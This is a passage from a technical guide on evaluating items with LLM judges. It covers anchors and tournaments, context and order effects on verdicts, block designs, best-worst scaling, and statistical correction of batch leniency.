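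A computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the user can set one strength to zero. The model accounts for the strength of each opponent, so a win over a strong summary counts for more than a win over a weak one. This allows fair comparisons between items that faced different opponents.

The formula also shows why an anchor should be close in quality to the items. Suppose two items have strengths of 3 and 4. They win 95% and 98% of the time against an anchor with strength 0, a difference that takes many comparisons to detect. If the anchor has strength 3.5, they win 38% and 62% of the time, which takes fewer comparisons to detect.

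The model gives each item a single strength, so it can't represent circular results. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, all three get the same strength. Averaging over the contradiction is often reasonable, but you can't tell from the fit which comparison was wrong.

Xu and colleagues compared a round-robin tournament with AlpacaEval's usual single anchor, correcting both for the judge's preference for long answers. With the tournament, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.950 to 0.964 and Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, the increase in tau means that four more of the 190 pairs of models were in the order people preferred. The tournament also showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, so the new opponents may not account for the whole gain.

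Correcting for length mattered more. That correction alone raised the Spearman correlation from 0.814 to 0.950 with the single anchor. A preference for long answers affects comparisons with every opponent, so changing opponents does little to remove it.

A round-robin tournament among 20 models needs 190 pairings per prompt, while comparing each with a single anchor needs only 19. To reduce the number of pairings, Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-wise iterative matchmaking, modelled partly on Swiss-system chess tournaments, which pair players with similar results. Each new model is first compared with a random opponent from those already ranked. The program then refits the strengths, picks the opponent whose strength is now closest to the new model's, and repeats. The number of opponents grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of models already ranked, so a model joining 16 others is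 compared with only four of them.

By this rule, ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings instead of 190, and ranking 100 summaries takes 567 instead of 4,950. On AlpacaEval, the shorter tournament agreed with people almost as well as the full one. It may work less well for individual summaries, because each pairing of summaries yields only one verdict, while each pairing of models covers hundreds of prompts. One wrong verdict early on can match a summary with unsuitable opponents.

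### Opponents in training

Anchors also appear in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Creative writing has no correct answer to check, so the score can come from comparing each response with another text. A fixed opponent causes an additional problem here because the model being trained keeps improving.

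*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opponent from the model's own current responses. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the program picks one at random as the reference. A judge compares the responses with the reference, and each gets a reward of +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. If the judge is consistent, the fifth-best response beats 11 of the 15 others, so it has about a 73% chance of a positive reward when another response is the reference.

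An unusually strong or weak reference gives nearly every response the same reward, so the program discards the prompt for that training step if 13 or more of the 16 rewards are identical. o3 caused the same problem when it was the anchor, but here the program can detect the bad reference and drop it.

Jia and colleagues considered using the best response from an earlier group as the reference, but rejected this because the model would soon outgrow it, and beating an outdated response would teach it little. Finding the best response would also require ranking the whole group, which their pairwise judge can't do without an additional model. They report no experiment comparing the two choices. Their trained model scored 3.84 on an in-house writing test, compared with 2.83 for one trained on pointwise scores, but the two runs used different judges as well as different references.

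When references vary during training, each response is compared with only one of them, so an unlucky draw can give a good response a negative reward. Training can still work because these errors partly cancel over thousands of responses. In evaluation, a reliable score for a single summary requires comparing that summary with several references and averaging the results.

The opponent can also follow a schedule. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt a list of reference responses from weakest to strongest, starting with one from the untrained model. When the model beats the current reference, the program moves to the next one. This keeps the opponent close to the model's level, but the program never moves back, so one lucky verdict can move the model to a stronger reference too early. Lei and colleagues also deliberately always show the judge the model's response second,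 because judges tend to favour the first. This constant handicap may be useful in training, but in an evaluation it would distort every comparison with the anchor in the same direction.

### Other responses as context for a pair

Extra opponents can also help a judge notice more about the two responses it is comparing. *Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first has various language models write further responses to the same task. The judge compares responses A and B separately with each of these and writes out its reasons. Those comparisons then go into the prompt for the final verdict on A and B.

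In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a tweet. Response A gives the right label but justifies it with words such as "grateful" that don't appear in the tweet. Response B gives only the label. The plain judge preferred A for its helpful explanation. When the judge compared A with a third response, it identified the invented words. It chose B when that comparison was included in the prompt.

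Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five sets of response pairs. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One verdict | 73.6% |
| Majority of 16 verdicts | 76.7% |
| Final verdict after reading 16 earlier verdicts on the same pair | 76.9% |
| Final verdict after reading 16 comparisons with other responses, chosen at random | 78.6% |
| The same, with selected and edited comparisons | 80.3% |

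The most useful comparison is between the third and fourth methods. Both give the judge 16 pieces of its own earlier reasoning, but only the fourth involves other responses, and it is 1.7 points more accurate. The other responses seem to have improved accuracy beyond what the extra reasoning alone did.

Selecting and editing the comparisons added another 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues kept the comparisons that A or B lost, because the judge's explanations covered faults in more detail than merits. They also used a language model to remove the verdicts from the text. Keeping only the comparisons that A or B won lowered accuracy to 76.5%, slightly below the majority vote.

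This method changes the information the judge has when it gives its final verdict, so it can reduce shared error, which averaging can't. It costs more than the majority vote because the user also has to generate the other responses and make a final call with a much longer prompt. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 85.0% on pairs designed to exploit judges' biases, but only from 82.1% to 83.6% on ordinary chatbot answers.

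### Choosing a pool of references

A single anchor should come from the middle of the quality range, while a pool of anchors should cover the range, with most of them near the items that are hardest to separate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a small trial is enough to detect a bad anchor. With ten prompts and at least eight models, the estimated share of informative comparisons correlated above 0.91 with the share on the full benchmark. If the references are scored examples, each prompt should include both low and high scores where space permits.

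How closely a reference has to match the task depends on its purpose. Lail and Markham got the same accuracy, 72.4%, whether their good example came from the same category of question or a different one. So an example may help set the scale even if its subject is unrelated. But a response meant to expose a specific mistake has to address the same task, as in the tweet example.

Labels need particular care because the judge may copy their errors. Lail and Markham labelled each example with a single score from the judge itself. If the judge overrates fluent but disorganised summaries, labels made this way repeat the mistake, and rotating the examples doesn't correct it. Averages of several human scores are safer. Anchors avoid the problem because the user needs only a rough idea of their quality, not a label. Summaries used as scored examples should stay out of the set later used to check the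 judge, since their human scores have already appeared in the prompt.

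## How companions can distort a score

A reference set can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the item. Some of these errors average out when the user reshuffles or redraws the set, but others remain no matter how many rounds the judge runs.

### Strong companions lower the score

A text may get a lower score after good texts than after bad ones. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with search passages that people had rated from 0 to 3 for relevance. They had an LLM judge score four or eight passages rated 2 twice, once after passages rated 3 and once after passages rated 0. The passages rated 2 were in the same positions in both prompts, so position can't explain any difference in their scores.

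GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B scored these passages lower after the highly relevant ones in every batch size tested. In batches of 8, GPT-4 did so for nine of the ten queries. Llama 2 70B showed the same effect in batches of 8, no clear effect in batches of 12, and a slight opposite effect in batches of 16.

Human assessors also tend to mark more harshly after seeing good documents. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling the LLM judge to act as someone with a particular personality. An open-minded persona reduced the effect in all eight test conditions with Llama 3 70B, but in only two of eight with GPT-3.5. They didn't check whether any persona made the scores more accurate.

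Redrawing the companions is a more dependable remedy. In a random batch of ten, the average quality of a summary's nine companions typically differs from the average of the whole pool by about 0.32 standard deviations. Averaged over five independently redrawn batches, the typical difference falls to about 0.14. With enough redraws, every summary has companions of nearly the same average quality, so any remaining shift is about equal for all 100 summaries and hardly affects their order.

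### Earlier verdicts in the same batch

A judge's verdicts on the companions can also affect its next verdict. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding gave 30 research proposals to three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each prompt contained all 30 proposals in a random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one after another. Li and Ding ran 200 of these batches per judge, using the same 200 orders for all three.

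Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Part of the gap would appear even if earlier verdicts had no effect. An accepted proposal is usually a good one, and because no proposal appears twice in a batch, the remaining proposals are slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, this could account for up to 3.4 points. Differences in strictness between batches have the opposite effect, because a lenient batch contains many acceptances next to each other. Separating these influences requires a single model that includes them all.

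Li and Ding use the following one:

P(accept) = σ(*θ* + *β* · *previous* + *γ* · *first* + *u*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *θ* is the proposal's quality as the judge assesses it. *Previous* is 1 if the judge accepted the preceding proposal and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the effect of accepting the preceding proposal. *First* is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 for the rest, so *γ* is the effect of being first. *u* varies randomly from batch to batch and makes the judge more lenient when positive and stricter when negative. The terms add up to the logit, or log-odds, of acceptance, which σ converts into a probability.

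All three judges were less likely to accept a proposal after accepting an earlier one. Gemini's *β* was −0.529, so a proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection has a 58% chance after an acceptance. For Claude, the previous verdict had about twice this effect on the logit scale, and acceptances two and three places back also lowered the chance of acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini showed clear effects from the verdicts one and three places back.

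Claude also strongly favored the first proposal in a batch. Li and Ding used Claude's fitted values to simulate batches of six equally good proposals. The first proposal had a 91% chance of acceptance. The second had only a 42% chance, because it nearly always followed an acceptance, and the other four had chances between 51% and 54%. With Gemini's values, the first proposal had a 66% chance and the others about 69%.

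GPT-5.4-mini's strictness varied the most from batch to batch. A proposal with a 50% chance in an average batch would have about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter, and about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. Every batch held the same 30 proposals, so differences in their quality can't explain this variation. The 100 summaries, however, are judged in batches of ten with different contents, so a high average may come from a lenient judge or from good summaries. The user has to work out which before correcting for leniency.

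To check the model, Li and Ding ran another 100 batches and predicted how often acceptances and rejections would follow each other at distances of one, two and three places. The 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies and were narrow enough to make this a real test. However, the model represents companions only by the verdicts they receive, so it can't be used to test whether a brilliant proposal makes the next one look worse than an acceptable one would.

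Earlier verdicts can also affect later ones when the items are in separate messages of one long conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers changed the model's most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. The average shift, relative to its spread, was about twice as large for items on which the model had wavered in a fresh conversation. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50. The paper's definitions of a positive and a negative shift contradict each other, so it's unclear from the paper whether models moved towards their earlier answers or away from them.

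### Finding the best item

The usual way to deal with such effects is to shuffle the items in every batch and average each item's verdicts. Li and Ding prove that the probability that this method picks the best item approaches 1 as the number of batches grows. Better items have a higher chance of acceptance in any context, and shuffling gives all items nearly the same mixture of contexts.

The mixtures aren't identical, because an item never follows itself. The proof therefore requires the best item's acceptance rate to exceed the second-best's by a small margin, which shrinks as the batch grows. With 30 items and Gemini's fitted value of *β*, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points. The proof covers only judges influenced by just the immediately preceding verdict, but simulations in which earlier verdicts also had an influence gave similar results.

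"Best" here means best according to the judge, since shuffling and averaging leave its shared errors in place.

### Balancing positions and neighbours

With only a few batches, random shuffling can give one item the favourable first position several times and another item none. A Williams design, which the statistician E. J. Williams published in 1949, prevents this. Over a complete set of batches, every item appears once in each position and comes directly after every other item once. For four items, the orders are:

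| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

A comes directly after C in batch 2, B in batch 3 and D in batch 4. Other items are balanced the same way. The user randomly reassigns the items to the letters for each new set of batches.

Li and Ding simulated six items, one slightly better than the rest, and counted how often the average verdict identified it. With Claude's fitted values, random shuffling identified the best item 46.7% of the time with 6 batches and 48.1% with 18. The Williams design raised these rates by 1.2 and 3.1 percentage points. With Gemini's values, it brought no detectable gain, because position had almost no effect on the judge's verdicts.

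Balanced orders need no extra calls, so even a small gain justifies using them, but the design suits small sets best. Most of the unevenness is in the first position, which matters less as the batch grows. A complete design also needs the same items to appear together in as many batches as there are items. Ten summaries would have to be judged together for ten rounds, so the user would lose the benefits of new companions.

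### Comparing groups of items

Averaging can badly mislead a user who compares two groups, such as the proposals written by two different models. The usual method compares the groups' average acceptance rates, but Li and Ding define a group's quality as the average of its items' *θ* values. Two groups can have the same average *θ* and different average acceptance rates because σ is nonlinear.

Suppose group A has two proposals with qualities of −3 and 1, and group B has two proposals, each with a quality of −1. Both groups average −1. Leaving aside order and strictness, the judge accepts A's proposals 4.7% and 73.1% of the time, an average of 38.9%. It accepts each of B's 26.9% of the time, so group A appears 12 points better.

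This happens because the curve gets steeper as the chance of acceptance rises towards 50%. Raising quality from −1 to 1 adds 46 percentage points, while lowering it from −1 to −3 subtracts only 22. The curve flattens above 50%, which reverses the effect. If every quality in the example were two units higher, group A would average 61.1% and group B 73.1%, so the more varied group would appear worse.

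Running more batches doesn't help, because it brings the measured rates closer to 38.9% and 26.9% and makes a statistical test more likely to find a difference between the groups. Li and Ding simulated this with 15 items per group. The groups had equal average quality but very different spreads, so the test should have found a difference 5% of the time. Using average acceptance rates, it found one 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. With 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher rate in 98.1% of the simulations.

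Changing the order or the companions wouldn't remove this bias. With Williams designs, the more varied group still came out ahead 98.5% of the time. Even a judge that scored every proposal alone would produce the same 12-point difference in the example above, because the example has no order or batch effects.

Whether the difference is an error depends on what the user wants to know. A funding agency may only care how many proposals pass, in which case 38.9% against 26.9% is the right comparison. The difference is a bias relative to Li and Ding's target, which is average quality on the logit scale. On that scale, the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance of acceptance is larger than the difference between 50% and 60%, and not every user would want that weighting.

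For users who do want the logit average, Li and Ding recommend fitting their model to the individual verdicts and comparing the estimated qualities. In the same simulations, the standard test on the fitted model found a difference where none existed 3.8% to 5.5% of the time. A second test, which repeatedly resampled whole batches, did so 18.2% of the time with 30 batches and 6.0% to 8.2% with more. When one group was better and the spreads were equal, the fitted model detected the difference about as often as the simple averages.

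The model needs a lot of data. Li and Ding also simulated a judge with Claude's three-verdict memory. With 30 batches, the resampling test on the fitted model gave false positives about a quarter of the time, almost as often as the simple averages did. The test's false positive rate fell to around 6% only with 90 or more batches, far more than the five rounds a user might run.

They also tried both methods on a real comparison. Two statistical methods had each produced a list of related terms from statistics papers, and the three judges decided whether each pair of terms was meaningfully related. Human assessors had preferred the newer method's list. After 160 batches, the results were:

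| Judge | Average acceptance rates | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Newer method better | Newer method better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | Newer method better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older method better | No clear difference |

The fitted model came closer to the human verdict, but this is a single comparison of 30 pairs. The human verdict also comes from the paper that introduced the newer method, and Li was that paper's lead author. Many pairs, including 60% of those Gemini judged, received the same verdict every time. Such verdicts show that a pair's quality is very high or very low, but not how high or low. The estimates for these pairs therefore depend partly on an assumption that Li and Ding added to keep the estimates finite.

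Their analysis covers only accept-or-reject verdicts. Scores from 1 to 5 can also compress differences near the ends of the scale, so a similar bias is possible, but its size would need a separate calculation.

### Earlier scores for the same item

Averaging several rounds is most useful when each round is a fresh judgment. If the prompt includes the item's score from an earlier round, the judge may adjust its new score to fit. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the criteria. Another added a statement that the text was a revision, an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

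Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

This experiment used only failing earlier scores, so it can't show whether a high one would raise the new score. The exact value of the earlier score sometimes made little difference. On one story, GPT-4.1 became almost certain to give a score beginning with 4 instead of 5, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. The attempt number and the mention of a revision may also have contributed to the drop.

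A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a pull towards earlier results. GPT-4.1 sorted a company's messages into three compliance categories. For 219 messages, the researchers added a wrong label to the prompt as the earlier result. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the model chose that wrong label 18.7% of the time, up from 11.4%. An older model had mislabelled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged them afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the older model's label.

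Other people's opinions can also influence a score. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), feedback from readers or a previous judge raised scores in every configuration tested. Changing the option labels or the stated author moved scores by at most 1.57 percentage points.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier results does not reliably solve the problem. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages but did not reduce the drop in scores on the one summary they tested. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

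Leaving earlier results out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem. Each round should start in a new conversation, and a program that uses earlier scores to form the next batches should not show them beside the summaries. Otherwise the first round gets too much weight. Suppose five rounds would have had independent errors, but each later score moves a third of the way towards the first. The average then has 29% of a single round's error variance instead of 20%, about the same as averaging 3.5 independent rounds. The scores would also agree more closely, which a user could mistake for greater reliability.

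### Several criteria in one prompt

In SummEval, people rate summaries on four criteria, and a user may want the judge to score all four in one call to save money. The two 2026 studies introduced earlier found that scoring several criteria in one call usually lowers accuracy, but each call covered only one piece of work, so they did not test scoring several items together.

The losses depend on how hard the evidence is to find. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the losses were largest on records of programming work, which averaged 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the research reports. All six judges tested did worse on the programming records when given four or five criteria per call. A judge checking several criteria has to find different pieces of evidence scattered through a long record. People labelled the correct answers, and two independent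 groups agreed on 90.4% of them.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the smaller judge was more lenient when it checked all criteria at once, so it recognised more of the criteria that a response met but also approved more that the response didn't meet. Repeated calls also agreed with each other less often in seven of the eight settings, so a user who combines criteria to save calls may need more rounds to get equally stable scores. The judges were measured against the majority verdicts of three stronger models, which may share some of the judges' mistakes.

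When these verdicts served as training rewards, combining the criteria gave the better average result in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also produced more ties between responses, so the training process had less information about which response was better.

A prompt can easily combine several summaries with several criteria. Scoring ten summaries on four criteria requires 40 scores from one call. Neither study tested that combination, so a user who wants to show the judge companion summaries should start with one criterion per prompt.

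## Assigning items to sets and combining the rounds

Reshuffling the 100 summaries into ten new batches before each round takes no planning, and more careful schedules improve on it only slightly. How the user combines the scores can matter more, especially if the judge scores some batches more leniently than others.

### How often companions return

In a random round, summary 17 shares its batch with 9 of the other 99 summaries, so it meets any particular one with probability 9/99, or 1/11. Of the nine companions it has in one round, an average of 9 × 1/11, or about 0.8, return in the next. After *N* rounds, the expected number of different companions is

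99 × (1 − (10/11)ᴺ)

With random assignment, an item shares a set with an average of 17.2 different items after two rounds and 37.5 after five, compared with 18 and 45 if no companions were repeated. An item needs at least eleven rounds to share a set with all 99 others, and after eleven random rounds about 35% of pairs have never shared a set.

### Schedules that avoid repeats

With nine items in batches of three, a simple schedule brings every pair together exactly once. The user writes the items in a grid:

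| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

The rows, the columns and the two sets of diagonals each provide one round. A diagonal that runs off one side of the grid continues from the opposite side.

| Round | Source | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rows | ABC, DEF, GHI |
| 2 | Columns | ADG, BEH, CFI |
| 3 | Diagonals running down to the right | AEI, BFG, CDH |
| 4 | Diagonals running down to the left | CEG, AFH, BDI |

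Each item is grouped with two new items per round, so after four rounds it has been grouped with all eight others. Four random rounds would leave about 11 of the 36 pairs never grouped together. If A to I run from best to worst, the sets in round 2 are the ones *BatchEval*'s mixed-quality rule would produce.

The diagonals work because 3 is prime. They don't work as well in a ten-by-ten grid, where some pairs share a diagonal in both directions. The user can avoid this by using remainders after division by 11. The user numbers the summaries from 0 to 99 and treats the two digits as a row *r* and a column *c*, so summary 17 has row 1 and column 7. The first two rounds use the rows and the columns as batches. For each later round, the user picks a new multiplier *m* between 1 and 10 and puts each summary in the batch whose number is the remainder when *r* + *mc* is divided by 11. With *m* =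 2, summary 17 gives 1 + 14 = 15, so it goes into batch 4.

No two summaries share a batch more than once under this rule. The later rounds have eleven batches of nine or ten, so five rounds take 53 calls instead of 50. By the end, each summary has been judged alongside 42 or 43 others. The average quality of those others typically differs from the pool average by about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 under random redrawing, so the improvement is small.

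### Replication, balance and connectedness

Statisticians call such schedules block designs and judge them by several properties. Equal replication means all items appear equally often. Pair balance means all pairs of items share a batch equally often. A design is connected if a chain of shared batches links every pair of items. If A shares a batch with B, and B shares another with C, then A and C are linked even if they never share a batch.

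Full pair balance is often too expensive. If each of *v* items appears *r* times in batches of *k*, it has *r*(*k* − 1) companion places to divide among *v* − 1 other items. Each pair then meets

λ = *r*(*k* − 1) / (*v* − 1)

times, which has to be a whole number. Niu and Rosenberger (2018), in *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions*, worked on a university contest with about 200 posters and 100 judges, each of whom could review five posters. For 201 posters, even λ = 1 would require 50 reviews per poster and 2,010 judges.

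They simulated 1,000 such contests to find out which properties matter most. Their random assignment gave every poster at least one review but didn't equalise the numbers. Equalising them to within one review added, on average, slightly under one more of the 30 best posters to the winners. Also preventing any two posters from sharing more than one judge brought no detectable further gain. With every design, only about 18 of the 30 best posters typically won, because 2.5 reviews per poster leave a lot of noise. Randomly redrawing complete rounds already ensures that each item is judged equally often, which is the property that helped in these simulations.

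### JointRank and large sets

*JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) uses overlapping blocks to rank long lists of search results quickly. A language model ranks all the blocks in parallel, and the program converts each ranking into pairwise results. PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, then combines these into one ranking.

Dedov first simulated a model that always ranks a block correctly. The simulation had 100 items and 20 blocks of ten, enough for two appearances per item:

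| How the blocks are formed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Rows and columns of a grid | 0.76 |
| Two shuffles of the whole list, each cut into tens | 0.75 |
| Overlapping windows along the list | 0.68 |
| Each block drawn independently | 0.62 |

Drawing blocks independently leaves some items in no block, which explains its poor result. Shuffling the full list and cutting it into blocks includes every item, and also preventing repeated pairs raises the score by only 0.01. Each item in the simulation was twice as relevant as the next, so these scores depend mostly on the top few places.

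With a perfect ranker, making blocks larger helped more than adding blocks, because a block of *k* items yields *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons. But real models can lose accuracy as blocks grow. Across eight search datasets, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 51.4 when each passage appeared in two blocks of ten, but only 49.9 when each appeared in four blocks of 20.

Adding more rounds also soon stopped helping. When Dedov gave the same model 1,000 shuffled search results in blocks of 100, NDCG@10 was 68.7 with two appearances per passage, 70.9 with three and 69.3 with four. Putting all 1,000 into one prompt gave only 57.7.

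### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, the judge sees a small set of items, usually four, and names only the best and the worst. If it sees A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, the user learns the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the number of times it was best minus the number of times it was worst, divided by its number of appearances, so scores range from −1 to 1.

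Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the method by having people judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. They made twice as many random sets as there were terms, so each term appeared in eight sets. When they split the annotations in half, the two resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for a nine-point rating scale with the same number of annotations. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95.

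Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that using more distinct sets made little difference when the total number of annotations stayed the same. But they had ten people annotate each set, so repeating a set still brought in new opinions. A single language model can't provide opinions from different people, so Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, gave it new sets instead of repeating old ones.

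In one study, GPT-3.5 judged the intensity of emotions in about 7,100 tweets. Its average Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.62 when it rated one tweet at a time with the rating scale that worked best, 0.66 when it rated four tweets per prompt, and 0.78 with best-worst scaling. Showing several tweets together therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain. The rest came from asking for a choice instead of a rating and from putting each tweet in eight sets instead of one.

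The human scores also came from best-worst scaling, which may have favoured that method. Results were mixed on news headlines that people had scored with a rating scale. Best-worst scaling had the higher average over six emotions when each prompt covered one emotion (0.58 against 0.55), but the lower average when each prompt covered all six (0.57 against 0.61).

Increasing the number of sets from three to twelve for every tweet in the collection raised GPT-3.5's correlation only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained more in *CHEER-Ekman* (Duong, Luong and colleagues, 2025), which used it to decide which of six emotions each of 1,350 sentences expressed. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of cases found, rose from 40.2 with two sets per sentence to 50.6 with 36, then levelled off at 49.8 with 48 and 49.5 with 72.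 At 36 sets per sentence, the model reads each sentence 144 times for every emotion, far more than most users could afford for full news articles.

### Means, ranks and batch offsets

The plain mean is the usual way to combine rounds. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* notes that it also leaves fewer ties than a majority vote when scores are whole numbers. But a generously scored batch raises the average of every item in it.

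Leniency can vary considerably between batches. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, a batch one standard deviation more lenient than average would raise a proposal's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 66%, even with Gemini and Claude, the steadier judges.

A user can estimate these shifts by fitting a value for each item and an offset for each batch:

score = item value + batch offset + remaining error

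A computer finds the values and offsets that minimize the sum of the squared remaining errors. The method depends on items that appear in more than one batch. If summaries that scored 3 elsewhere all score 4 in one batch, that batch's scores are probably inflated.

Suppose the correct scores for four items, A, B, C and D, are 4, 3, 3 and 2. Round 1 has the batches AB and CD, and round 2 has AC and BD. The judge scores every item correctly except in batch CD, where it scores both items one point too high.

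| Item | Deserved score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Plain mean | Mean rank | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.25 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |

The plain mean puts C half a point above B, although they are equally good. The fit gives them the same value and recovers every gap exactly. It estimates an offset of 0.75 for batch CD and −0.25 for each of the others.

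All four fitted values are a quarter of a point too high. Adding a constant to every item and subtracting it from every batch leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the data can't determine the overall level. The usual convention makes the batch offsets average zero, which spreads the extra point over all four batches. The shift doesn't affect a ranking, but a user with a pass mark needs human scores to set the level.

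The user can do the calculation in a spreadsheet, starting with the plain means. The user estimates each batch's offset as the average amount by which its scores exceed its items' current means, subtracts the offsets from the scores, recalculates the means, and repeats the process until the means stop changing. In the example, the false gap between B and C falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one pass and to 0.125 after two.

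Mean rank, the average of an item's places within its batches, also gets this order right, because a shift common to a whole batch doesn't change any item's place. But ranks discard the distances between items and depend heavily on which other items are in the batch. Even if a judge ranked every batch perfectly, the 20th-best of 100 summaries would typically land five or six places too high or too low after five random rounds in batches of ten. Accurate scores would not produce this error.

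### When the fit is worth using

Random redrawing already reduces the error from offsets. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, averaging five rounds reduces it to about 0.13. Estimating the offsets adds error, because each estimate rests on only ten noisy scores. For 100 summaries and five rounds, this raises the variance of the differences between summaries by roughly 11%. The fit therefore beats the plain mean only if the variance of the offsets is more than about an eighth of the remaining variance. If the remaining standard deviation is 0.6 points, the standard deviation of the offsets has to exceed about 0.2 points.

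A random-effects model is a compromise between the two. It treats the offsets as draws from a distribution centred on zero and removes only part of each estimated offset. How much it removes depends on how much the offsets seem to vary. Niu and Rosenberger recommend it for their poster judges.

None of these methods corrects every effect of companions. A single offset can't capture the effect of a strong summary that lowers only the next summary's score. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to rise in a batch that is scored generously.

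### Why subtracting the batch average fails

Subtracting each batch's average score from the scores in it treats real differences in quality between batches as differences in how generously the judge scored. Suppose one batch contains summaries that deserve 5 and 4, another contains summaries that deserve 2 and 1, and the judge scores all four correctly. After subtraction, both batches have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the summary that deserves 2 appears better than the one that deserves 4.

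More rounds reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the earlier four-item example, subtracting the averages leaves A at 0.5, B and C at 0, and D at −0.5. The order is right, but the gap between A and D has shrunk from two points to one. Subtraction distorts scores less when batches have nearly the same average quality, which *BatchEval*'s mixed-quality rule is meant to ensure. The fit doesn't require similar averages because it compares each item's scores across batches.

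### Batches with no link between them

The fit fails if the batches never exchange items. Suppose A and B share one batch in both rounds, C and D share the other, and the scores in each batch are always 4 and 3. C and D may deserve 4 and 3, or they may deserve 3 and 2 and the judge scored their batch one point too high. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and repeating the same batches wouldn't show which is correct.

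Redrawing complete rounds almost always prevents a disconnected design. Dedov found that two shuffles of 100 items into tens produced a connected design in all 1,000 simulations. Sparser schemes are riskier. In the simulated poster contests, where each judge's five posters formed a batch, 27 of the 1,000 random assignments were disconnected. A random-effects model still gives an answer then, but only by assuming that the judges in the separate groups are equally strict on average.

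Some sets can't share items. A search passage that answers one query may be irrelevant to every other query, so comparing passages within each query produces a separate scale for each query. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) link these scales through shared criteria in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. The judge first compares the passages for each query. It then answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every passage, such as whether the passage answers the query directly.

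A statistical model uses these answers to shift and stretch each query's scores until passages with equal scores are equally likely to meet each criterion. This doesn't change the order of passages within a query. Across queries, the Spearman correlation between the average score and the average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The stretching factor differed about threefold between queries, so shifting the scores alone would not have been enough. Users whose batches differ greatly may also need to check whether the scores in each batch are stretched differently.

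### Keeping a few items in every batch

A user can also link batches by putting the same few items in all of them. Test designers do this when different students take different versions of an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that items or examinees common to several versions let designers put all the versions on one scale.

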